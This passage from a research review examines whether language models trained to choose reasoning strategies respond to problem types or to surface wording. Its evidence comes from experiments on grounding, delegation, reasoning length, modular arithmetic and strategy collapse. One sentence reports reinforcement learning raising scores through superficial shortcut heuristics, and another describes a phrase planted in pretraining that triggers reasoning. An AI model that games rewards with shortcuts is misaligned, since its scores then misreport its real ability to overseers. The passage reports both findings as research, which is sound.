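where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. The text marker receives 1 − Aᵥ. The score estimates the probability that a grounded attempt beats a text attempt. If three of the four grounded attempts succeed and one of the four text attempts does, the averages are 0.75 and 0.25, both variances are 0.1875, and the grounded marker scores about 0.79. These scores affect only the marker. The rest of each trace is reinforced according to how its own reward compares with those of all eight attempts.

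Both parts of this design mattered. Ordinary reinforcement learning, which neither forced the model to try both modes nor scored them against each other, strengthened the model's existing preference for grounding. A second round of supervised fine-tuning, on traces from whichever mode had done better, was even worse, producing a model that chose grounding for every question on five of eight benchmarks.

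The table shows results for the 3-billion-parameter AdaVaR. The first four benchmarks are mainly mathematical, and MMStar is mixed. V* tests whether a model can find small objects, POPE tests whether it reports objects that aren't there, and SpatialScore tests spatial reasoning.

| Benchmark | Grounded share after fine-tuning | Grounded share after reinforcement learning | Accuracy with free choice | Accuracy, grounded only | Accuracy, text only |
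|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MathVista | 31% | 2% | 69.8% | 66.1% | 68.1% |
| MathVision | 5% | 0% | 24.5% | 22.1% | 23.0% |
| MathVerse | 1% | 0% | 35.2% | 33.9% | 34.9% |
| WeMath | 78% | 0% | 33.8% | 32.1% | 32.6% |
| MMStar | 90% | 51% | 59.3% | 56.3% | 58.5% |
| V* | 98% | 99% | 77.1% | 76.4% | 58.6% |
| POPE | 94% | 100% | 88.2% | 88.2% | 84.6% |
| SpatialScore | 96% | 59% | 18.9% | 18.5% | 17.7% |

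The final model usually picked the mode that worked better, which raised its score on V* by about 18 points over using text alone. Some of the smaller gains did not come from choosing a mode. On MathVision, MathVerse and WeMath, the model almost always chose text, yet it scored 0.3 to 1.5 points higher than when the researchers forced it to use text. One possible reason is that the model started again in the other mode if it reached 8,192 tokens (small pieces of text) without an answer, and chance may account for the rest.

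### Does AdaVaR read the problem or the style of the benchmark?

Li, Zhao and colleagues conclude that AdaVaR selects modes according to context, even for individual questions. They compared it with a rule that uses text for every mathematics benchmark and grounding for all other benchmarks. AdaVaR averaged 50.8%, compared with 49.8% for the rule.

A solver that recognised only which benchmark a question came from would therefore do almost as well. More than half of the remaining gap comes from the four mathematics benchmarks, where AdaVaR and the rule made the same choice at least 98% of the time. Most of the rest comes from MMStar, where AdaVaR beat the rule by 3.0 points. But the rule uses grounding for every MMStar question, and if it had used text instead, AdaVaR's lead would have been 0.8 points.

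The MMStar results at least show that the model distinguishes between questions within a benchmark. It chose grounding for 92.2% of natural images, 39.4% of artworks, 4.5% of diagrams and none of the geometry figures. This is consistent with a model that recognizes problem types, since a box can locate a bus but not an angle. However, a model that had learned to use boxes on photographs and words on line drawings would behave in nearly the same way. The two models would choose differently if asked for the perimeter of a garden in a photograph with the side lengths written on it, or if asked to find one small symbol in a diagram.

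The researchers counted a selection error when AdaVaR chose the wrong mode for a question that the other mode could have solved. On natural images, text made up 7.8% of the model's choices but 8 of the 67 selection errors, or 12%. If the model switched to text only when the question called for it, text should have made up a smaller share of the errors than of the choices. This suggests that the model sometimes switches for other reasons, but the numbers are small, and it may switch mainly on difficult questions.

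Attention weights, which indicate how much a network draws on each part of its input, suggest that wording was the main influence. Just before AdaVaR wrote the marker, 97% of its attention went to text and 3% to the image. The attention concentrated on question words and on terms such as "perimeter", "area" and "person". This doesn't settle whether AdaVaR was responding to the problem or repeating a habit, because a word like "perimeter" is useful evidence about the type of problem but could also trigger a habit. The weights also don't rule out an influence from the image, because the network may already have carried information from the image into its representation of the question.

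The most direct evidence of habit comes from changing the training examples. Li, Zhao and colleagues repeated the training with three grounded examples for every text example, and then with the proportions reversed. After the same reinforcement learning, the model trained mostly on grounded examples chose grounding on 80% of SpatialScore questions and 64% of MMStar questions, compared with 40% and 43% for the model trained mostly on text. The proportions hardly mattered on the mathematics benchmarks and the two object benchmarks, where one mode is usually much better or the questions are very uniform. The initial examples thus seem to have given each model a default mode that it uses when the better choice is less obvious. Practice may also have made each model better at its more familiar mode, which would justify part of the difference, but both models were less accurate on SpatialScore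 than the one trained on equal proportions.

### Choosing when to split a problem

Text models can have more than two ways to reason to choose from. *HERMES* (Li, Goswami and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that lets a model hand tasks to fresh copies of itself, up to three at a time and in two rounds. The copies can all attempt the whole problem, try different methods, or solve separate parts of it. They can also check an answer, check the steps behind it, or settle a disagreement between answers.

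Before it was trained to delegate, Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model, solved 37.1% of 238 competition problems on its own and 16.2% when it could delegate. The researchers first trained it to imitate successful examples from two stronger models, Claude Sonnet 5 and DeepSeek-V3.2. In reinforcement learning, the program initially set whether the model searched for solutions or checked them, and the model gradually made more of these decisions itself. Accuracy with delegation rose to 47.3%, while accuracy without it barely changed.

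After training, the model split competition problems into parts much less often, but still often split problems from a synthetic set. Many of the synthetic problems benefit from splitting because they join two or three independent questions. One asks the model to count the four-digit numbers whose digits sum to 12, do an unrelated calculation, add the two results, and give the remainder when the sum is divided by 1000. Li, Goswami and colleagues conclude that the model was choosing strategies to suit the problem and had not learned a fixed pattern of delegation.

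The first half of that conclusion is well supported, but the second is less certain because the same procedure produced 500 of the training problems. To remove obvious cues, the researchers had Claude Sonnet 5 rewrite every problem in one of four styles, without labels such as "Problem 1" or any hint that the parts were independent. But the rewritten problems kept the single letters that stand for the intermediate answers, and the final step of adding them and taking a remainder. A model could learn to split a problem whenever these features appear.

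Their synthetic set includes *chaining* problems, in which the answer to one question determines which of three others the solver must answer. These problems use the same letters and final step as the problems with independent parts, but the solver has to work through them in order. Comparing how often the model splits each kind would be a better test, and close to a crossed one. Li, Goswami and colleagues instead compare synthetic problems with competition problems, which differ in many other ways.

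They also found that the model's strategy depended on its progress. In the second round it often switched to checking, and otherwise it tended to continue with its first strategy. The model may be judging what the solution needs next, but it could equally be imitating the stronger models, since at least 95% of the example traces from each of them included checking. The strategy labels are also somewhat uncertain. Claude Sonnet 5 assigned them, and when it labelled a small sample twice, the two sets agreed 79.4% of the time.

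### Choosing whether to reason at length

In *When2Think*, Shim, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained a model to decide whether to write a long reasoning trace or answer directly. The model chooses how much to reason rather than which method to use, but the same question arises about what its choice depends on. They trained the 1.5-billion-parameter model on about 40,000 competition mathematics problems, with half of its attempts in each mode.

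The reward gives a small bonus for saving effort. Before training, the researchers measured how often the original model solved each problem and how long its answers were. A correct answer then earns

r = 1 + 0.05λ − α

where α is 0.9 times the original success rate. For a direct answer, λ is 1. For a long trace of length T, λ = exp(−αT/τ), where τ is the original model's average length on that problem. An incorrect answer earns −α.

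If the original model always solved a problem, α = 0.9. A correct trace of average length (λ = 0.41) then scores 1.02 before the subtraction, compared with 1.05 for a correct direct answer. Direct answering therefore scores at least as well on average if it succeeds at least 97% as often as reasoning at length. On a problem that the original model solved one time in ten, it would have to succeed 99.6% as often. The model isn't given these success rates, so it has to predict from the question alone whether a direct answer will be enough.

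It seems to have learned to predict this fairly well. On MATH-500, the share of long traces rose steadily from about 0.2 on the easiest of five levels to over 0.7 on the hardest. On AIME problems from 2024 and 2025, the model always reasoned at length. At the easiest MATH-500 level, it answered 95.8% of problems correctly and used 619 tokens on average, compared with 1,199 for the original model.

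Choosing between reasoning modes saved the model effort but did not produce its improvement in accuracy. On the 2024 AIME, its chance of getting at least one correct answer in three attempts rose from 46.0% to 56.0%, but a version trained with the same reward and without the balanced trials of both modes reached 57.3%.

Shim and colleagues interpret the rising share as evidence that the model matches its effort to difficulty. But harder competition problems also tend to have longer statements and more notation, and the training data included AIME problems from 1984 to 2023. A model that had learned to associate certain wording with failure when it answers directly would show the same rise. One could distinguish these explanations by giving the model a trivial sum in the style of an AIME problem and a difficult problem in the plain wording of a school exercise.

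### Why it is hard to choose at the start

AdaVaR and the When2Think model choose a mode before writing any reasoning. In *The Zero-Step Thinking*, Tan, He and colleagues (2025) studied how well models can make this choice without special training. They tested distilled versions of DeepSeek-R1 with 1.5, 7 and 32 billion parameters on school mathematics, MATH-500, AIME 2025 and GPQA. To make a model answer directly, they gave it a ready-made reasoning trace that was either empty or a statement that the thinking was finished. To choose between modes, they adapted methods that researchers normally use to decide when a model can stop reasoning.

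Asking the model whether to keep reasoning or answer often failed. When one method asked whether it could stop, the model always answered that it should continue. Another method asked the model to rate its confidence. With this method, the 7-billion-parameter model answered directly on 76.8% of MATH-500 problems and 60.0% of the much harder AIME problems, and its accuracy on GPQA fell from 47.5% to 29.3%.

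Methods based on the model's internal activity generally did better. A probe trained to predict correctness kept the same model within one point of its full accuracy on GPQA, but it saved only 3% of the tokens. No method was best across all models and benchmarks, and for the 7-billion-parameter model even the strongest sometimes did worse than choosing at random. The researchers picked the confidence thresholds for the internal methods by hand after seeing how they performed, so these results somewhat overstate how well those methods work.

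Because this task is hard, it is more plausible that models trained to choose how to reason at the start rely on surface cues. They have to decide from a single reading of the question, and familiar wording may be the easiest thing to use. But they may also use other information. Training could teach them to extract better information than these methods found, and the better results from internal activity suggest that some of it is already present in the models.

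Tan and colleagues also found that a mode's name can be misleading. When the 32-billion-parameter model received the ready-made trace on AIME problems, it wrote an average of 13,933 tokens, compared with 11,155 when it was free to think. They suggest that it started reasoning again in its answer. Similarly, AdaVaR in grounded mode solved a geometry problem using the ratios of a triangle's sides, without drawing any boxes. Counting markers shows only which mode the output is labeled with, so researchers still have to check the trace to see which strategy the model used.

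### Unfamiliar tasks and controls for surface cues

Three of the training studies tested tasks well outside their training subject. Wang and colleagues trained only on mathematics and found an average gain of 2.1 points on the science questions in GPQA. HERMES, also trained on mathematics, improved from 8.8% to 24.1% on FrontierScience when it could delegate, but the original model had scored 23.6% without delegating. Shim and colleagues included MMLU-Pro in their tests, which covers many subjects besides mathematics. AdaVaR's benchmarks were mostly new collections of familiar tasks, because its training already included mathematics, science, counting and locating objects.

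Better accuracy on a new subject shows that something useful carried over, but not necessarily the ability to choose a strategy. The model could have become better at executing one strategy, or learned a default that suits both subjects. The gain on FrontierScience, for instance, could come largely from learning to write clear instructions for the copies. To show that the ability to choose carried over, researchers would need to report which strategies the model chose on the new tasks and whether those strategies worked best there.

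Some of the studies varied surface features. Li, Zhao and colleagues slightly blurred AdaVaR's images, which lowered the grounded share on MMStar from 51% to 45% and left it almost unchanged on most other benchmarks. This rules out a strong dependence on fine image detail, but the blurred photographs are still recognizable as photographs. The rewritten problems in *HERMES* vary the prose style but keep the features that mark a composite problem. Neither check pairs one type of problem with the surface cue that usually accompanies another, so a model that chooses by problem type and a model that chooses by surface cue would make the same choices in both.

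## Experiments that plant known strategies in a model

Researchers studying a released model have to guess which strategies it learned in training, and often which one suits a given problem. They can avoid this by planting the strategies themselves. They invent a type of problem that is unlikely to appear in the model's earlier training data, write solutions that follow two or more known strategies, and train the model on those solutions. They then know which strategies the model learned and which one suits each problem, so a simple program can check the model's choices.

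Krishnamurthy and colleagues did this in *Select and Improve* with Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, an open model with 1.5 billion parameters.

### One problem, two directions

Their problems use arithmetic modulo 11, which has only the numbers 0 to 10. The solver divides any larger result by 11 and keeps the remainder, so 9 × 4 = 36 becomes 3. To make it harder for the model to fall back on ordinary arithmetic, the researchers replaced the numbers with symbols and shuffled their meanings for every problem. The symbol e10 might mean 7 in one problem and 5 in the next.

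In an *evaluation* problem, the model gets a starting value and a list of steps and must find the result. In an *inversion* problem, it gets the steps and the result and must find the starting value. One published evaluation problem, with its symbols converted back to numbers, starts from 7 and has three steps: add 3, add 10, multiply by 4. The table shows the solution in both directions.

| | Forward reasoning | Backward reasoning |
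|---|---|---|
| Start | The value is 7 | Call the unknown result x |
| First move | Add 3 to get 10 | Undo "multiply by 4" to get 3x, because 4 × 3 = 12, which becomes 1 |
| Second move | Add 10 to get 20, which becomes 9 | Undo "add 10" to get 3x − 10 |
| Third move | Multiply by 4 to get 36, which becomes 3 | Undo "add 3" to get 3x − 13, which equals 3x + 9 |
| Finish | The result is 3 | This must equal the start, so 3x + 9 = 7, which gives x = 3 |

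Both directions work, but solving backward requires carrying an unknown through every step and solving an equation at the end. On inversion problems, solving backward is easier. If the steps are "add 3" and "add 1" and the result is 3, a backward solver subtracts 1 and then 3 to reach −1, which is 10 modulo 11. A forward solver first has to build the equation x + 4 = 3.

### Three models that score 80%

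Krishnamurthy and colleagues fine-tuned three versions of the model on problems with two to five steps, half of each type. They trained one version on only forward solutions and another on only backward solutions. For the third, they picked the direction of each solution at random.

All three then solved about 80% of new problems of the same length. The forward-only model solved nearly all evaluation problems but only 60–65% of inversion problems. The backward-only model solved nearly all inversion problems but only 55–60% of evaluation problems. The mixed model had learned a good strategy for each type but chose between them at random, so by the accuracy formula its score fell about halfway between 100% and 60%.

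Random choice is what supervised fine-tuning should produce from such data. Li, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Heterogeneous Reasoning in Large Language Models*, work out what a model that fits mixed training data perfectly would do. After writing a partial trace y for problem x, it gives strategy s the weight

P(s | x, y) = πₛ(x) pₛ(y | x) / Σⱼ πⱼ(x) pⱼ(y | x)

Here πₛ(x) is the share of training solutions to x that use strategy s, and pₛ(y | x) is the probability that a solution using s begins with y. Before the trace begins, strategy s has weight πₛ(x), which was one half for both types of problem in the mixed data. Once the trace contains a step that only one strategy would produce, the other strategy's weight drops to zero and the model continues with the strategy it started.

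Li, Song and colleagues trained a model on two strategies for solving a search puzzle. Breadth-first search examines every option one step away before going deeper, and depth-first search follows one option as far as it goes before backing up. The 4-billion-parameter model, trained on an unlabelled mixture of the two, solved 99.2% of test problems, slightly more than models trained on either strategy alone. On 94.5% of a smaller set of problems, its eight attempts included at least one correct solution using each strategy. The model could therefore use both strategies, but it had no reason to choose between them because either one works on every puzzle.

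### What reinforcement learning changed

Krishnamurthy and colleagues next used reinforcement learning on longer problems of six to nine steps. In a separate condition, they kept the training problems at two to five steps. The table shows the percentage of new six-to-nine-step problems that each model solved in one attempt.

| Model | Training | All | Evaluation | Inversion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
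| Forward only | Fine-tuning | 57.0 | 97.1 | 10.7 |
| | then reinforcement on 2–5 steps | 48.0 | 91.7 | 9.3 |
| | or reinforcement on 6–9 steps | 58.3 | 99.3 | 11.0 |
| Backward only | Fine-tuning | 24.5 | 11.9 | 38.9 |
| | then reinforcement on 2–5 steps | 18.4 | 10.1 | 25.6 |
| | or reinforcement on 6–9 steps | 50.8 | 11.6 | 96.0 |
| Mixed | Fine-tuning | 47.0 | 64.3 | 27.1 |
| | then reinforcement on 2–5 steps | 60.0 | 91.5 | 32.2 |
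| | or reinforcement on 6–9 steps | 95.7 | 97.1 | 94.1 |

With the longer training problems, the mixed model more than doubled its score and did well on both types. The backward-only model became very good at inversion problems but stayed at about 12% on evaluation problems. The forward-only model was already good at evaluation problems and made no progress on inversion problems. It never learned to work backwards, although half the training problems would have rewarded it for doing so.

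A related experiment used problems that chain several parts together, using the answer to one part in the next. Reinforcement learning on chains of three to five parts helped only if the fine-tuning data had included chains of two. Knowing how to solve the separate parts wasn't enough. Krishnamurthy and colleagues note that this conflicts with an earlier study in which reinforcement learning did teach a model to combine skills it already had.

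### Separating better choices from better execution

The mixed model could have improved by choosing strategies better, by making fewer mistakes, or both. Krishnamurthy and colleagues used a rule-based program to label each trace as forward or backward. Within about 40 steps of reinforcement learning, the model was using forward reasoning on evaluation problems and backward reasoning on inversion problems. After that, it kept improving because fewer of the traces that used the suitable strategy contained errors.

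The single-strategy models are a useful comparison because they cannot switch strategies, so any gain must come from executing their one strategy better. The backward-only model, for example, rose from 38.9% to 96.0% on inversion problems.

Reinforcement learning on short problems separates the two effects from the other side. It did not improve execution on longer problems in either single-strategy model. The mixed model nevertheless rose from 64.3% to 91.5% on evaluation problems, almost exactly the forward-only model's score after the same training. This is what one would expect from a model that had learned to choose the forward strategy there without getting better at it. (The overall scores in these rows are less reliable. They imply a test set with about 47% evaluation problems, compared with about 54% in the other rows, which exaggerates the forward-only model's decline.)

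The single-strategy scores also give a rough estimate of each effect's size. A model that always chose the suitable strategy, but executed it only as well as the single-strategy models did after fine-tuning, would solve roughly 70% of the longer problems. A model that executed both strategies as well as those models did after the full training, but still chose at random, would solve about 55%. The mixed model started at 47.0% and reached 95.7%. These figures support Krishnamurthy and colleagues' view that selection was the main source of the gain. But the effects depend on each other, because skill at working backwards helps little when a model works forwards on half its inversion problems.

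### Matching strategies to problems or settling on one

Reinforcement learning can also raise a score by making the model use its most successful strategy on every problem. Krishnamurthy and colleagues checked for this by making 75% or 90% of the training problems evaluation problems. With the 90% mixture, a model that always worked forwards would get about 90% of the answers right. But the mixed model learned to answer nearly every problem correctly, and the share of its traces that used forward reasoning settled close to the share of evaluation problems.

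The runs on skewed data also show that counting reasoning patterns can mislead. Forward reasoning became much more common in these runs because more of the problems suited it, but someone who saw only the traces might have concluded that the model had developed a general preference for it.

When all the problems are of one type, the best outcome is for a model to use the same strategy every time. Tsilivis, Malach and colleagues (2025), in *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning*, trained small models to multiply long strings of +1s and −1s. Some training solutions gave the answer immediately, and others wrote out the running product. Answering immediately is extremely hard to learn for long strings, so models that did so were guessing.

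The models first learned to use each kind of solution as often as it appeared in the training data. But when they always picked the most likely next symbol, they wrote out the running product only if more than about a third of the training solutions had done so. Let p be the share of these long solutions. A long solution always begins by copying the first number, while a guessed short answer matches that number half the time. After writing that number, the model gives weight p to continuing and (1 − p)/2 to stopping, so it continues only when p exceeds one third. Reinforcement learning led models that started below this threshold to use the long method on every problem, and their accuracy rose from chance to 100%. The task let Tsilivis and colleagues' models learn which strategy works, but gave them no occasion to learn when to use it.

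Matching strategies to problem types was also less robust than the main results suggest. In additional runs on arithmetic modulo 11, Krishnamurthy and colleagues used five times the normal learning rate for reinforcement learning. In three of four settings, the mixed model finished with only 51–54% of its answers correct, compared with 96–98% at the normal rate. A model using a single strategy would score about the same, but the scores alone aren't enough to tell whether these models had settled on one.

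Strategies are harder to follow in a model when nobody planted them. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, used reinforcement learning to train a 14-billion-parameter model on 48,000 mathematics problems, then compared 16 answers from before training with 16 from after it on each of 240 questions. A language model grouped the answers by strategy. The average number of strategies per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66, yet 12.7% of the later answers used a strategy absent from the 16 earlier answers to the same question. Training may have created some of these strategies, or they may have been rare before. A strategy that a model uses 3% of the time has about a 61% chance of not appearing in 16 attempts.

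A wider repertoire does seem to help larger models. In *Selecting Diverse SFT Traces Improves Post-RL Generalization*, Zhang, Wu and Li (2026) chose a varied set and a similar set of solutions from the same pool, fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on each, and gave both models the same reinforcement learning. On kinds of puzzle that were missing from fine-tuning, the model trained on varied solutions solved 16.9 percentage points more problems within eight attempts. Across the whole test, it solved 1,133 problems that the other model missed, and missed 53 that the other model solved. This agrees with the finding that reinforcement learning needs several strategies, but Zhang, Wu and Li did not measure whether the models matched strategies to problem types.

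### Did the model learn the problem type or the wording?

Krishnamurthy and colleagues' mixed model clearly learned to treat the two types of problem differently, but it is less clear how it told them apart. In the published examples, an evaluation problem applies its steps to a named symbol and ends with "What is the result?" An inversion problem applies them to "an unknown element x", states the result and ends with "What is x?" Further experiments changed the size of the number system, the number of steps, the mixture of types and the training settings, and chained problems together, but did not reword either kind of question. A model that relied on the word "unknown" would have scored as well as one that worked out which quantity was missing.

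Other experiments of this kind show that a phrase alone can change how a model reasons. In *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data*, Wang, Dravid and colleagues (2026) replaced "step by step" with "duck duck goose", which otherwise has no connection with mathematics, throughout the text used in a late stage of a model's pretraining. When they added "Think duck duck goose" to mathematics problems, the model's accuracy was 17%, compared with 6% for a model trained on the unedited text.

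Yang and colleagues, whose models learned to search the web when they saw an irrelevant tag, also tested how consistently a cue must accompany factual questions in training to trigger searches. The cue was an instruction about answer format. When at least 80% of the training questions with this instruction were factual, adding it to mathematics problems caused many unnecessary searches. At 80%, the search rate on one set of problems rose by 11.7 percentage points. At 70% or below, the effect almost disappeared. They ran each condition only once, so the exact threshold is uncertain. The type of cue also mattered, since tags that suggested programming had little effect on web searches even when they always came with factual questions.

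The wording in *Select and Improve* would make a strong cue on both counts, because it always accompanies the problem type and "unknown" fits naturally with working backwards. But unlike Yang and colleagues' tags, it also carries relevant information. The statement that the starting value is unknown makes the problem an inversion problem, so a model that understood the problem would rely on those words too.

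Separating the two explanations would require a crossed test, which would be easy to build in this setting. For example, the invented question "Applying these steps to e10 gives an unknown element x. What is x?" poses an evaluation problem in the wording of an inversion problem. A model that had learned the type would work forwards and succeed about 97% of the time, while a model that followed the wording would work backwards, which succeeded only about 12% of the time on longer evaluation problems. This gap is so large that a few dozen questions would be enough. The test should also include inversion problems that avoid the usual phrases, such as "These steps turned some element into e8. Which element was it?"

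Cheng and colleagues' theory helps explain why training alone doesn't settle the matter. They study a simplified model that first picks a strategy s and then carries it out. Under their assumptions, reinforcement learning on problems x₁, x₂, … changes the choice on a new problem x′ according to

P_after(s | x′) ∝ P_before(s | x′) × Πᵢ [P_after(s | xᵢ) / P_before(s | xᵢ)]^c(x′, xᵢ)

The exponent c(x′, xᵢ) measures how much the model's representation of the new problem overlaps with its representation of a training problem. When c is 0, the training problem has no influence, and when c is 1, the full change in preference carries over to the new problem. The result of the crossed test would therefore depend on what the representation records. An evaluation problem that mentions an unknown element would get the preference for working backwards if the representation mostly records phrases, but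 the preference for working forwards if it records which quantity is missing. The equation holds in either case, but it assumes that the representation stays fixed and that the training problems don't overlap with one another, which is unlikely in a real language model.

The range of the test problems also limits the conclusion. The model scored 95.7% on new problems with six to nine steps, the same lengths it was trained on during reinforcement learning, so these problems are out-of-distribution only relative to the fine-tuning data. In a version with up to 15 steps, the model was again trained and tested on the same range.

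The run with short training problems is more informative, because the model was trained only on problems of up to five steps. It scored 91.5% on longer evaluation problems, which it could only do by working forwards on almost all of them, so that choice carried over to greater lengths. Its 32.2% on inversion problems is harder to interpret, since even the backward-only model scored just 25.6% after the same training. The choice of strategy on evaluation problems may not carry over in other experiments, as Pang and Wang's model often stopped using its method on harder problems.

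### When training favours memorising

The solution a model learns also depends on the variety and length of its training. Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, studied this for *in-context learning*, where a model uses the earlier part of its input to predict what comes next. They trained small transformers, the type of network behind current language models, from scratch on three artificial tasks.

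The simplest task uses urns filled with coloured balls in different proportions. Each training sequence consists of balls drawn from one of D urns, and the model has to predict the next ball without being told which urn it is. Two ideal solutions are possible:

- The *memorising predictor* M knows the contents of the D training urns. It works out how likely each urn is, given the balls so far, and averages their predictions accordingly.
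- The *generalising predictor* G allows for any urn. It estimates the proportions from the balls it has seen, after adding a small count for each colour so that no colour starts at zero.

Suppose one training urn has 80% red balls, the other has 20%, and six of the first ten balls drawn are red. The first urn is 16 times as likely as the second, so M gives a probability of about 76% that the next ball is red. G adds one imaginary ball of each colour to the count and predicts 7/12, or 58%. M predicts better if the balls come from one of the training urns. If they come from a new urn with 60% red balls, G gets closer to the truth as the sequence continues, while M assigns more and more probability to the 80% urn.

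M is a memorising solution in a limited sense. It can handle new sequences, but only if they come from a familiar urn.

To see which predictor a trained model h resembled, Wurgaft and colleagues compared their predictions using a *relative distance*:

d_rel = (r + 1)/2, where r = [d(h, G) − d(h, M)] / d(G, M)

The function d measures how much two sets of predictions differ. A relative distance of 0 means the model behaves like G, and 1 means it behaves like M. Models trained on few urns behaved like M, and those trained on many behaved like G. At intermediate numbers, they first resembled G and then moved towards M as training continued. A model could thus lose a solution that worked on new urns while its predictions on the training urns improved.

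Wurgaft and colleagues explain this as a trade-off between accuracy and simplicity. They treat training as if it gradually weighed the evidence for the two predictors. After N training steps on D urns, the logarithm of the odds in favour of M is

η(N, D) = γN^(1−α) ΔL(D) − ΔK(D)^β

The first term compares loss, the measure of prediction error that training reduces. ΔL(D) is G's average loss on training sequences minus M's, so it is positive when memorising predicts them better. Its weight grows as training continues, but each additional step adds less because networks learn less from it.

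The second term, ΔK(D)^β, is the difference between the complexities of the two predictors, each raised to the power β and scaled by a constant. M is more complex because it has to store the contents of every urn, while G needs only a short rule. Wurgaft and colleagues estimated each predictor's complexity by compressing its code and data and measuring the size of the result. They assume that networks start with a bias toward simpler solutions, so this term counts against M.

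The model's prediction is then a weighted average of the two predictors, with weight 1/(1 + e^(−η)) on M. When η is 0, they have equal weight. Solving for that point gives the training time at which memorising takes over:

N* = [ΔK(D)^β / (γΔL(D))]^(1/(1−α))

Adding urns raises M's complexity and shrinks its advantage in loss, because a large enough collection contains an urn close to almost any new one. Both changes delay the takeover, and the delay grows faster than the number of urns. If α were 0.5, doubling the fraction in brackets would make N* four times as large. If the two predictors became almost indistinguishable on the training data, the takeover might never happen.

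The formula fits the experiments well, including training runs that Wurgaft and colleagues did not use for fitting. They adjusted only three numbers, α, β and γ, for each set of runs. On a regression task, the formula's predictions explained 97% of the variation on average. Wider networks memorised more, which corresponds to a smaller penalty for complexity in the fitted formula.

*In-Context Learning Before Specialisation* (2026) also derives this order of events theoretically, for a model of documents on different topics. The amount of data needed to learn the general solution doesn't depend on the number of topics, while the specialised solution needs more data as topics are added. With enough topics, the general solution therefore appears first and lasts longer before the specialised one replaces it. Two predictors are not always enough, and *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context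 learning in transformers* (2026) compares four, which differ in whether they memorise and how much they use the order of the sequence.

These models predict balls and numbers. They don't write traces or choose between ways of solving a problem, so any application to language models is an extrapolation. Still, the formula may explain why more training would not remove the wording problem in *Select and Improve*. In the urn task, M and G make different predictions on the training data, so more data can favour one over the other. But a rule based on the word "unknown" and a rule based on the missing quantity make the same choices on every problem that Krishnamurthy and colleagues used. Their losses are therefore equal, and the first term stays at zero however long training lasts, leaving only the preference for simplicity. That preference favours the solution that generalises in the urn task,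 but with two fixed question templates, looking for a single word may well be the simpler rule.

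## A strategy learned in training that disappears on harder problems

In *Select and Improve*, a model that had learned to work forwards on short problems kept doing so on longer ones. The model that Pang and Wang trained, by contrast, often stopped using its step-by-step method on harder problems and guessed instead.

### Working back from an output

Each problem gives the Python code of a function on strings of digits and an output, and asks for several different inputs that produce that output. One of the functions keeps a running total of the input digits and, at each position, squares the total and writes the last digit of the result. The input 121 has running totals of 1, 3 and 4, whose squares are 1, 9 and 16, so the output is 196.

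Suppose a problem asks for two inputs that give 196. The first total must end in 1 or 9, the second in 3 or 7, and the third in 4 or 6, because no other digits have squares ending in 1, 9 and 6. Choosing 1, 3 and 4 gives the input 121, and choosing 9, 3 and 4 gives 941. Pang and Wang call this way of working back from the output *derivation*. In *enumeration*, the solver guesses a whole string, runs it through the function and tries another if it fails. Eight of the 1,000 three-digit strings produce 196, so a random guess succeeds one time in 125. For the six-digit output 119641, a random guess succeeds one time in 15,625, while derivation needs three more steps than it did for 196.

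Pang and Wang wrote 24 such *many-to-one* functions, in which several inputs can share an output. They used 18 for training and kept six for testing. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a 7-billion-parameter model, by reinforcement learning on 50,000 problems. The held-out functions share building blocks with the training functions, such as comparing neighbouring digits and keeping running totals, so the in-distribution test requires only modest generalisation.

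Three of the four shifts make the problems harder by requiring more answers, using longer outputs, or both. The fourth, called Length Change, uses six new functions whose outputs are one digit longer or shorter than their inputs. These functions also use remainders after division by 5, and the published example has a nine-digit output and requires three inputs. A failure on this shift therefore can't be attributed to the change in length alone.

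A program runs each submitted input through the function and calculates

score = min(c, k) / max(k, m)

where k is the number of inputs required, m is the number submitted and c is the number of different correct ones. If a problem requires three inputs, two correct ones score 2/3, and three correct ones with one wrong one score 3/4. The accuracy figures are averages of these scores, so they include partial credit.

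Pang and Wang had Gemini-3.0-Flash label the strategy in every trace, including those with wrong answers. A trace counted as derivation if equations supplied most of the digits, even if the model also tried a few cases, and as enumeration if the model guessed most of the digits and then checked them. Gemini's labels matched human labels on 96 of 100 randomly chosen traces.

### Where derivation gave way to guessing

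Pang and Wang call the model trained only on many-to-one functions Mono. On held-out functions with outputs and numbers of answers in the training range, Mono scored about 90% and used derivation 85% of the time. It scored above 80% when it had to find more answers. But on the three harder shifts it used derivation less than half the time, and on Length Change its score fell to 6%.

They call this *reasoning-strategy collapse* and argue that two common explanations don't fit. Mono could use derivation, since it did so successfully on unfamiliar functions. Its usual method on familiar problems was also sound, not a shortcut that happened to earn reward. *Limits of Generalization in RLVR* describes such shortcuts on two combinatorial problems, where reinforcement learning often raised scores by strengthening superficial heuristics.

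Huang, Xu and Li (2026), in *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy*, use "strategy collapse" differently, to mean a change during training in which a model comes to rely on a single strategy for each problem and its accuracy then drops abruptly. Mono kept both strategies and switched between them as the problems changed. If further training had made it derive every answer, that would have ended the collapse in Pang and Wang's sense but might have counted as a collapse in Huang and colleagues' sense.

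The strategy labels don't fully separate which strategy the model chose from how well it carried it out. The judge had a third label for traces that were mostly repetition, and under its instructions such a trace could begin with valid derivation. Pang and Wang counted all these loops as enumeration in their main results. Most of Mono's failures were loops that ran until the model reached its token limit. Some of the apparent change of strategy may therefore come from traces in which the model chose derivation, got stuck and started repeating itself.

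It is also unclear how common this collapse is. Pang and Wang chose their base model because the task was at the edge of its ability. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct reached only 27.1% on familiar problems after training, and Qwen3-4B-Instruct reached 97.8% after 20 training steps, so the researchers studied neither further. Some larger models respond to difficulty differently. *Measuring Progress in Reasoning Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification* (2026) found that several recent models switched strategy more often per thousand tokens on harder mathematics problems, and some gave up sooner. DeepSeek V4 Pro's failed attempts averaged 79,100 tokens at the easiest level and 54,800 at the hardest. Mono, by contrast, tended to repeat itself until it ran out of space.

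### Adding functions with only one answer

Pang and Wang then trained a second model, Mixed, on equal numbers of many-to-one and *one-to-one* problems. In a one-to-one function, each output comes from exactly one input. One such function reverses the string and adds 1 to every digit, with 9 becoming 0. The one-to-one problems resemble the tests less than Mono's training problems do, because they require only one answer.

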